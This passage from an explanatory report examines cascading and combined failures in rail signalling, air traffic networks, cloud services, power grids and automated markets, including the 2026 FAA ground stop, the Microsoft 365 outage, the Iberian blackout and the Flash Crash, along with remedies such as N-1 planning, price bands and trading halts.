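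The faulty circuit would have mattered much less on a line with one signalling system. Removing the protective distance also did no harm until another train approached from behind. The authority closed the section of line next to Joo Koon until 2018 so that trains would not pass from one system to the other, and reopened it after moving the whole line to the new signalling.

### The American ground stop of 13 November 2026

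The sectors of American airspace are loosely coupled, but the centres that control them share a telecommunications network. L3Harris Technologies runs the network for the FAA and was replacing its copper lines with fibre. In May 2026 the company described its method as "build-then-switch" and claimed to be adding 150 to 200 network paths a month without disrupting operations (L3Harris, 2026).

On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary account of the failure, reported in Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He returned on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the device from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, which set off a cascade over a backup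 copper line and flooded the network with messages.

The flood reached about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. It made radio and radar data unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft en route. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the new routers had kept working, while Cisco equipment from 2001 had not (Burke, 2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*). A second device, which L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier, also began to flood the network. Investigators did not yet know why, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*.

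The trouble started at about 3:30 p.m., and the FAA soon halted departures nationwide. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, and every aircraft landed safely. L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites, which stabilized the network, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days.

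L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) have explained the failure differently. Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that the switch from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. HPE, whose subsidiary Juniper Networks made the new device, disputes the word "router". Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, told Burke (2026), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*, that the device is a simple bridge between old circuits and modern networks. He said it had worked as L3Harris configured it, with multicasting turned on, though this job did not need that feature. Multicasting sends the same message to many recipients at once.

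Cisco, which made the older routers, also blamed L3Harris, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. In an analysis seen by the Journal, Cisco wrote that the two makes can work together, but that L3Harris had put devices with a broadcasting feature at the edge of the network when they are better suited to its centre. Cisco also wrote that L3Harris prolonged the outage by being slow to detect the instability. On 2 December, Duffy told senators that the equipment was sound and that the fault lay in how L3Harris had configured and placed it, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. He also admitted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better.

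These accounts are mostly compatible. Each company stresses a condition someone else controlled, and several of those conditions may have been necessary for the failure. Bedford emphasized the fibre fault and the forced installation, but MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he also said the episode had exposed a design flaw. A technician's mistake at one remote site should not be able to disrupt most of the country's control centres.

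Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had caused so much trouble when 68 earlier ones had not. Their success suggests that the device alone was not enough to cause a failure, but it is weak evidence that the design was safe. If one installation in 1,000 met a dangerous combination, there would be a 93 per cent chance of completing 68 without trouble. L3Harris had more than 3,600 routers to convert, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. At that rate, it should have expected three or four failures.

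The network had failed in a similar way in November 2009, when the company that ran it, a predecessor of L3Harris, installed a replacement router with a configuration error that blocked three-quarters of the routes on two linked networks. eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* lists an alarm for overloaded processors among the safeguards that did not work. In the 2026 failure, hours passed before an FAA employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado.

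After the ground stop, the FAA paused installations of the new devices, turned off broadcasting on about 60 of them, and began to reconsider whether to keep doing such work at remote sites during the day. It also plans to have another company monitor L3Harris. L3Harris has asked Cisco for a software change. The cause is not settled. *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*, in The Straits Times, reports that the FAA has been unable to interview the technician. Duffy says L3Harris withheld its network logs, which the company denies. On 2 December he asked his department's inspector general to investigate. *The Wall Street Journal*'s article, published after that request, added Cisco's analysis but no official finding.

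Cuts to both the primary and the secondary data cable in the same network had already stopped flights at the two main Dallas airports in September 2025. A second cable gives little protection if nobody repairs the first before the second is cut, or if both follow the same route.

### Which failures needed a combination?

A single flight plan was enough to cause the British failure. It would have stopped the system on any day, with any number of identical backups. The unusual combination was entirely inside that one message, which made this failure the easiest of the five to find in advance. A tester could have found it by feeding the system routes with repeated waypoint codes.

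On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor was enough to make MCAS push the nose down, but not enough to cause a crash. A Lion Air crew landed safely with the same fault the day before the first crash. The crashes also required a crew who could not identify the problem or could not correct it in time. The sensor fault itself made this more likely, so it would be misleading to call the crashes a coincidence of two failures. If Airbus is right about the A320, one particle was enough to upset an aircraft with the vulnerable software, though that aircraft recovered.

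The Joo Koon collision is the clearest case of a true combination. It required a faulty circuit, a line with two signalling systems and a following train, none of which would have caused a collision alone. The American ground stop was probably also a combination, since the new devices had run elsewhere without trouble and the fibre fault had not disturbed the network before the technician arrived. But nobody can say which conditions were essential until investigators reproduce the flood with and without each one.

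The harm depended less on the number of conditions than on whether the system could stop safely. British and American controllers could keep aircraft on the ground and still land those already flying, so the failures of their systems delayed passengers and cost airlines money. The pilots of a MAX diving soon after take-off could not stop while someone looked for the fault.

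## How do failures spread through power grids and cloud services?

Power grids and cloud services cannot pause while someone looks for a fault, because customers use them all the time. When one part shuts down, its work moves to the parts still running. Customers notice nothing if those parts have enough spare capacity. Otherwise, the extra load can cause a cascade, in which each failure overloads the remaining parts and makes them fail too.

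### A hundred servers

Suppose 100 servers share 75 units of work. Each has a capacity of one unit and fails if its load goes above 95 per cent of that. Normally, every server runs at 75 per cent. If 14 servers are out for repair, the other 86 run at 87 per cent. If all 100 are working and 10 extra units of work arrive, they run at 85 per cent, so no server fails in either case.

If both happen at once, 86 servers share 85 units and run at 99 per cent. When the first one fails, the load on the rest rises to 100 per cent. After ten failures it is 112 per cent, and after 43 it is 198 per cent. Every failure makes the next one more likely, so an overload that began only four points above the limit can take down all the servers. (Forced selling can spread losses through financial markets in a similar way.)

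The margin starts at 20 points. Losing the servers uses 12 of them and the extra work uses 10, so an engineer who tested each event separately would find at least eight points left. Together, the two events use 24 points rather than 22, because fewer servers are left to share the extra work.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the day before the American ground stop, most users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. The failure began in a gateway, a large group of servers between users and many Microsoft 365 services. Four days later, Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, published an explanation, reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026). He wrote that three conditions together caused the outage.

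One was a latent defect in a fix that Microsoft had begun installing on the gateway's servers in July. Under certain loads, the defect caused lock contention, which iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains as many tasks queuing for the same shared resource, and the server stopped responding. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because its laboratories used a different mix of traffic and focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the queuing was worse on newer machines with more cores.

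The next condition was extra load from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service. Microsoft runs two separate gateway systems so that many services can switch from one to the other when something goes wrong. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams made this switch as a routine safety measure, which moved its traffic onto gateway servers that Exchange Online could not run without.

Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's server capacity was also out of service. Lamanna said this was due to an unrelated problem the day before, but Microsoft later reported that it was due to maintenance, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

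The outage started at 16:20 UTC, at the peak of American traffic. Requests piled up until some servers stopped responding. Microsoft's traffic system sent their users to healthy servers, which then failed in the same way. The gateway consists of thousands of partitions, but the barriers meant to contain the damage failed because of what Lamanna called "a separate issue", which he did not explain. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive. Lamanna gave that figure for the whole gateway, but El Cronista reports it for North America only, so it is unclear how far the collapse went elsewhere.

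The Microsoft outage disrupted services in more than 70 countries and led British hospitals to cancel some operations, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). An early estimate by the Anderson Economic Group put the losses at about $7 billion. The outage also affected the tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI systems to Microsoft 365, and both companies reported errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

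Lamanna said that the gateway had enough spare capacity to cover the missing servers. That was true, since nothing went wrong until the load rose. But the defect had lowered the load at which a server would fail, and nobody at Microsoft knew this, so since July the safety margin had been smaller than it looked. In the invented example, if a defect lowered the limit from 95 to 86 per cent, the loss of 14 servers would be enough to start a cascade, even without extra work.

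### Why restarting the servers did not end the outage

When Microsoft's engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they stopped responding again. The conditions that had started the failure mattered much less by then. By 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, Microsoft had concluded that the problem was the number of missing servers, not a surge in traffic. Teams and several other services moved off the gateway and recovered early, which removed the extra load that had helped start the failure, but Exchange Online could not move and stayed down until the following afternoon.

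In 2021 Nathan Bronson and colleagues described this pattern in computer systems as metastable failure, meaning an overload that persists after its trigger has gone. It persists because the overload creates more load, often through retries. Suppose that in the example of the hundred servers, programs retry each failed request twice. Once every request is failing, 75 units of work become 225 units of requests. Even if engineers then repair every server and remove the 10 extra units of work, the servers will still face more than twice the load they can handle.

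The same servers with the same work can therefore run smoothly at 75 per cent load or stay overloaded at 225 per cent, depending on what happened earlier. To end the overload, engineers must cut the work to about 31 units, less than half the normal amount, so that the load stays below 95 per cent even with retries. Requests then start to succeed, the retries stop, and the engineers can restore the rest of the work.

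Microsoft's outage was not a pure case, because the restarted servers still had the defect. But the gateway had run with it for months, so the defect alone cannot explain why the servers kept failing. Microsoft's response also fits the diagnosis. The company limited the amount and type of traffic reaching the damaged servers and restored service in stages, checking at each stage that the servers were stable, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (2026).

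Removing the defect was also slow. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one made several months earlier, so engineers wrote an update. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to service. They updated the servers in large groups, sometimes more than half of a region at a time.

Email has some slack, which limited the harm. Email systems queue messages they cannot deliver and keep trying to send them. Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours, a sensible precaution given that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. It found no business messages permanently lost.

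### The N-1 rule

Grid operators have planned for cascades for decades, mainly through a rule called N-1. A grid with N elements, such as lines, transformers and generators, must keep working within its limits after losing any one of them. Suppose three lines supply a city and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). Together they could carry 300 MW, but the rule allows only 200 MW, because two lines must be able to carry everything if the third fails. After a loss, operators rearrange the grid so that it could survive another.

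The rule is practical because engineers can check it. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses to simulate, but 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Operators can add particular pairs to the list, such as two lines on the same towers, but they cannot examine every combination.

N-1 gives little protection against a second loss that comes before operators have responded to the first. It also doesn't cover dangers that arise without the loss of an element, such as many plants reducing their output together. And the simulations used to check it are reliable only if they correctly assume how the surviving equipment will behave. In Spain, generators were supposed to help control the voltage and to stay connected while it remained within certain limits, but many did neither.

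### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. It stopped trains and put out traffic signals. A much smaller power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 did the same, and caused problems for self-driving cars.

In most large blackouts, a power line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, and these become overloaded and disconnect too. Bialek's *Iberian blackout* (2026) gives the 2003 blackout in Italy and the 2006 blackout in Europe as examples. Servers can fail in the same way when a failed server's work moves to the others and overloads them. In Spain's 2025 blackout, the voltage rose too high, which tends to happen when lines carry too little power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, appointed a panel of 49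 experts to investigate. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes this as the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that alternating current carries back and forth without delivering it to customers. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Operators need generators, or large coils called shunt reactors, to absorb the reactive power and hold the voltage down.

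Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, as Spanish rules allowed. A plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, however high the voltage was. Several conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have. The shunt reactors worked, but staff had to switch them on by hand.

In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators calmed these oscillations with standard measures, including cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but the measures left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to switch on the rest.

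The following sequence comes from the panel's briefing (ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026) and a summary of the panel's 472-page report (Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power, and the voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 MW of generation |
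| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Generators disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment. This is sensible for each owner, but a disconnected plant no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises further for neighbouring plants. Rooftop solar panels also switched themselves off as the voltage rose.

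Spain's grid had hardly any voltage margin to interrupt this loop. Most of Europe runs its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid at no more than 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin between the highest permitted voltage and a mass disconnection was therefore zero for some plants and 5 kV for others. With a 420 kV limit, it would have been 15 or 20 kV.

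Many plants did not meet even this requirement because their owners had set them to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules permitted, or instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. At one substation near Badajoz, the grid voltage was 435.4 kV when the plants disconnected, though Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the loss of generation may already have affected the reading.

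Both countries' automatic defences then worked as designed but did not help. They disconnect customers when a shortage of generation makes the grid's frequency fall. Disconnecting customers does not lower a high voltage and tends to raise it further, because it lightens the load on the lines.

The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Wind and solar plants could have provided some of that capacity, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains that nobody required them to, and that the Spanish grid operator was waiting for its regulator to approve new rules. In the same simulations, even much more inertia, the resistance to sudden changes that heavy spinning generators give a grid, would not have kept Spain in step with Europe, though some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of it.

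That operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". This is correct if every disconnected plant counts as a separate loss. But many of them disconnected because earlier disconnections had raised the voltage. N-1 is supposed to cover the consequences of a loss as well as the loss itself, so a grid that collapses within half a minute of losing one transformer seems to have failed to meet it.

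Red Eléctrica's argument is stronger for the minute before the transformer disconnected, when the voltage was already climbing without a short circuit or other single event to start it. An N-1 check that assumed working voltage control would have missed the danger. That is a serious weakness in the rule, but it doesn't make the blackout unforeseeable. UKERC, a British energy research centre, considers the conditions challenging but manageable, and the panel found similar causes behind a 2024 grid failure in southeast Europe.

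### Remedies and what they cost

Spare capacity is the obvious protection, and it can be cheap. Four more servers would have prevented the cascade in the hundred-server example, because the remaining 90 would have shared the 85 units at 94 per cent of capacity. But someone has to know both the limit and the combination in advance to make that calculation. Microsoft had spare capacity but was wrong about the limit. Spain already owned many of the shunt reactors it needed, so the panel recommends switching them automatically. It also wants Spain to keep to the 420 kV limit, which will require either more equipment to absorb reactive power or existing plants to absorb more of it.

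Plants could also stay connected through brief voltage spikes, as the panel recommends. This would help the grid but put the plants' equipment at some risk, so their owners have little reason to do it unless a regulator checks the settings.

Load shedding cuts off some customers to save the rest, and it works best early. When 86 servers face 85 units of work, refusing 4 units is enough. If operators wait until 40 more servers have failed, they must refuse 42 units, or about half the work. Operators who act early will sometimes cut off customers when the system would have recovered unaided. On a grid, shedding can also reduce supply, because disconnecting a neighbourhood disconnects its solar panels too.

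Smaller partitions limit how far a failure can spread, but each partition has less spare capacity to draw on. Our hundred servers can lose any 21 and still carry 75 units of work. If we divide them into ten separate groups of ten, a group fails when it loses its third server. Total failure becomes much less likely, but small failures become more common unless the owner buys spare servers for every group. Microsoft has accepted this trade-off. It plans smaller failure zones, a partitioned gateway and a change to how Teams switches between gateways, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). It will also have to make sure the barriers hold, since the gateway had partitions in November. In the Iberian blackout, disconnecting the lines to France kept the rest of Europe running but also cut Spain off from outside help.

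A gradual restart leaves some customers waiting for service they could already have had, but restarting too fast can delay service even longer. Spanish operators tried to restart several regions from local power stations, a procedure called a black start, but failed in Galicia, Andalucía and elsewhere and had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Solar plants that operators could not control made the small restarted grids unstable, and some generating and distribution companies lost their telephone links. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public networks.

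## How do automated markets fail, and which margins protect them?

A market's spare capacity is the amount that people are willing to buy near the current price. When someone sells more than that, the price falls until new buyers appear. Unlike a power line's capacity, it can vanish within minutes, because buyers are free to leave and tend to do so when prices move fast. Regulators and exchanges limit the orders that firms can send, interrupt trading after large price moves, and make traders post cash against possible losses.

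### Forced selling

Suppose an investor holds assets worth 100, bought with 10 of its own money (its equity) and 90 of borrowed money. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is ten, the most its lender allows. If prices fall by 2 per cent, the assets are worth 98, the debt is still 90 and the equity is 8. The investor may now hold only 80 of assets, so it must sell 18, nearly a fifth of what it owns.

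Whether the sales shrink or grow depends on the buyers. If selling 18 lowers prices by another 1 per cent, the investor loses 0.8 on its remaining assets and must sell 7.2 more. Each sale is smaller than the last, and the cascade dies out. But if buyers are scarce and the same sale lowers prices by 3.6 per cent, the investor must sell about 26 more. In this example, the second sale is larger than the first if the first lowers prices by more than 2.5 per cent. Other investors who hold the same assets with borrowed money suffer the same losses and may have to sell too.

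An investor can keep a safety margin by borrowing less than the lender allows. With leverage of eight when the limit is ten, it could absorb a fall of about 2.8 per cent in asset prices before it had to sell anything. But it would hold a fifth less in assets for the same equity and earn less in good years, so competition discourages investors from keeping such a margin.

### The crypto cascade of October 2025

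Perpetual futures are contracts that never expire and let people bet on the price of a cryptocurrency without buying it. A trader posts collateral worth a fraction of the bet. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a trader loses all $1,000 of their collateral when the price falls by roughly 10 per cent. Exchanges automatically close such positions, which they call liquidation. Closing a bet on rising prices means selling, so each liquidation can push the price down and trigger others.

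If the price moves too fast, an exchange cannot close a losing position before the losses exceed the collateral, and an insurance fund covers the shortfall. When the fund runs low, the exchange forcibly shrinks the winning positions of traders who bet the other way, a step known as auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that several major exchanges, including Hyperliquid and Binance, did this on 10 and 11 October 2025. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports from the time that called the episode one of the largest liquidation cascades in crypto derivatives.

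Auto-deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent but can leave careful traders exposed. Someone who owns bitcoin may bet on a fall in its price as insurance. If the exchange closes that bet during a crash, the trader still owns the bitcoin but has lost the insurance. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026) points out that the choice of rule determines who bears the burden and how much risk remains.

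*Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compares seven major cascades of this kind between May 2022 and October 2025, or about one every six months, so they are not especially rare. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much of each price fall came from forced selling. Binance no longer publishes data on individual liquidations, so the study had to infer them from the number of open contracts and the pattern of trading.

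### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The most famous crash in an automated market began with a voluntary sale. US share prices had already fallen by more than 4 per cent that day, partly because of bad economic news from Europe. Soon after 2:40 p.m. they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures.

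The joint report, which *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quotes at length, starts with a mutual fund company that wanted protection against a fall in the shares it held. At 2:32 p.m. the company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly that completed the sale.

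A volume rule is meant to slow a sale when the market is quiet. It can also speed one up when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, because each trade adds to the volume even if nobody wants to keep the contracts. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9 per cent rule sells about 900 in the next. If nervous traders raise the volume to 30,000, it sells 2,700, although there may be no more buyers who want to keep them. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes this loop, in which selling raised the volume and the volume sped up the selling. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or nearly 2,700 a minute. According to the joint report, an earlier sale of the same size took more than five hours.

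During those 13 minutes, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to increase them bought about 50,000, according to the report passage reproduced in Mother Jones (2010). The fast traders who normally buy from one customer and sell to the next could not fill the gap of roughly 30,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts on that day or the three days before. Other traders bought futures while selling shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

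The market's margin, its supply of buy orders, had been shrinking for hours, but the usual indicators did not show it. Gregg Berman, who worked on the SEC's side of the investigation, gave the figures in a speech (Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*). In the morning there were orders to buy about 100,000 contracts at various prices. By mid-afternoon there were fewer than 50,000, by 2:40 about 15,000, and a few minutes later about 1,000. The number of orders close to the current price stayed steady for most of the afternoon, so traders who looked only at those orders could not see that the orders further away were disappearing.

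At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. They do this when a chain of stop orders would move the price by more than six index points. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. More buyers came forward and the price soon began to rise.

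The trouble in individual shares then got worse. Many trading firms had automatic limits that stopped their programs when losses or price moves grew too large. Others stopped because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed most of the buyers, much as Spanish power plants worsened the voltage rise by disconnecting to protect themselves. Procter & Gamble's shares went from 23 per cent down to their low of 36 per cent down in one minute. Berman was struck that the whole market lacked $25 million in buy orders at the earlier price. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before, some at a penny or less.

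### How much did the large sale matter?

The company sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering. The sale was therefore not enough to cause a crash by itself. Nautilus notes that firms like this one may make dozens of similar trades a year without harm. Berman answers that the sale had a delayed effect, changing how other traders behaved over several minutes. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought no single factor was to blame (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). He mentioned the nervous mood, heavy volume and shortage of buyers as well as the sale.

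High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade many times a second, got much of the public blame for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade over four days and found that these traders reacted to price changes in the same way during the crash as before it, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. A sudden change of strategy by high-frequency traders therefore probably didn't start the crash, but this doesn't mean they steadied the market. Berman reported that in the stock market they took about as much liquidity as they provided, sold as prices fell, and traded much less after 2:45.

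Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Normally, traders called arbitrageurs buy a share or future where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, so a large seller in one market indirectly reaches buyers in all of them. Menkveld (2017) argues that these links weakened before the crash and left the seller with only the buyers in its own market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. The abstract of their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, describes the evidence as suggestive. That seems fair, because the order of events fits their explanation, but growing panic could have both driven the arbitrageurs away and lowered prices.

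CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, said its market had kept absorbing orders in an orderly way. It pointed out that futures prices moved within a much narrower range at the height of the incident than the prices of a fund that tracks the same index. But that comparison covers roughly 2:45 to 2:50, around and after the five-second pause, so it is little evidence of how the market behaved in the preceding minutes, when nearly all the orders to buy had gone.

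In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating prices. His plea does not establish that he caused the crash, and economists who studied the trading data thought it highly unlikely that he did. The volume rule, the missing buyers and the firms' private limits explain most of the crash.

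### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares, failed because of its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a program at Knight that split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had bought or sold so that it would stop once an order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved that count to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. The move left Power Peg, still unused, unable to stop when an order was complete.

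In July 2012 Knight replaced the old code with code for a new trading service. Programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe as long as every server had the new code. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth read the flag as an instruction to run Power Peg and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

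Before trading opened at 9:30 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Once trading began, engineers tried to find the fault while the program kept running. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

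Three of the conditions (the broken count, the reused flag and the missed server) were harmless until they occurred together. Knight could have prevented most of the damage without foreseeing that combination. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, and at that morning's average trading rate, positions would have passed it in about a second. But the limit was not connected to the program that sent orders. Knight's monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

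Knight could have noticed this after a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking what else might send bad orders. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control their access to markets.

### Limits on orders

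That rule was already in force at the time of the failure. It requires brokers to automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. Each broker sets its own limits, reviews them at least once a year, and has its chief executive certify that they comply.

A limit of this kind works whatever the reason for the bad orders, but it is hard to set. A tight limit will block genuine orders on the busiest days, when customers most need to trade, while a loose one can let a faulty program do serious harm before reaching it. Knight did have a price limit, which kept orders within 9.5 per cent of the best price in the market. It did not cover the 212 orders that morning, and even if it had, it would not have stopped a program that bought far too much at ordinary prices.

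Limits can also make a market-wide fall worse, because many firms may reach them at the same time. Setting them at different levels would help, but no firm would choose to have the loosest limit in a crash.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading when prices move too far too fast. Within months of the Flash Crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in a share whose price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. The pause was meant to make all firms stop together rather than at different times. It could come too late to prevent trades at absurd prices, so in 2013 exchanges began replacing it with price bands, which forbid trades outside a certain range.

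For most large companies' shares, the price band is 5 per cent either side of the average price over the past five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. When sellers are stuck at the lower edge for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Smaller companies' shares have a band of 10 per cent because their prices normally move more. Bands are wider near the close of trading.

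Trading across the whole stock market also stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, unless it is late in the day. At 20 per cent, trading stops until the next day. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The Flash Crash did not trigger a halt because the Dow fell by about 9 per cent at its worst.

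Neither safeguard can replace limits on orders. In 37 of the stocks that Knight's program traded, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. In many of the others, the price moved too little to trigger a pause, so Knight could go on losing money.

### Do halts calm markets?

The five-second pause in 2010 is the best evidence that halts can work. Prices stopped falling immediately, even though the mutual fund company still had tens of thousands of contracts to sell. Computers had driven the feedback too fast for people to react, so even a very short break gave buyers a chance to return. But this is only one case, and prices might have recovered anyway.

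The main worry about a trading halt is that investors who expect one at a certain price may hurry to sell before then, and so push the price to the threshold. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this argument in 1994, and economists call it the magnet effect. In one example, China introduced rules on 4 January 2016 that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day when it fell by 7 per cent. Falls in the index triggered both halts that day and again three days later. The second time, the index reached the 7 per cent threshold only about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator abandoned the system that night.

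American experience has been better. Falling prices triggered the market-wide halt four times in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but never reached the second threshold. The following year, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and didn't need to be redesigned. Its members run the system, so they had some interest in that conclusion. All such studies are also limited because prices near a threshold are usually falling because of bad news, and nobody can observe how fast they would have fallen without the halt.

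The design probably explains much of the difference. China's thresholds were only two points apart, in a market where falls of 5 per cent had been common the year before. Reaching the second threshold left investors unable to sell until the next day. The American thresholds are six or seven points apart, and a fall of 7 per cent is rare.

Pausing trading in individual shares can disrupt the pricing of funds that hold them, even when each pause is reasonable. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in fewer than 500 securities, many of them exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. With some shares paused and others trading, arbitrageurs could not work out what the funds were worth, so they stopped keeping the funds' prices in line with the value of their shares.

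### Initial margin

Halts give traders time, but markets also need money to cover losses. In futures and many other markets, that money comes through a clearing house, which stands between every buyer and seller and pays one if the other fails. If a member defaults, the clearing house must take over its positions and close them, which can take days. It collects initial margin from every member in advance to cover the losses that could build up in that time. Members also pay for their losses each day.

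A simple way to calculate initial margin is:

margin = multiplier for the chosen confidence × daily volatility × √(days needed to close the position)

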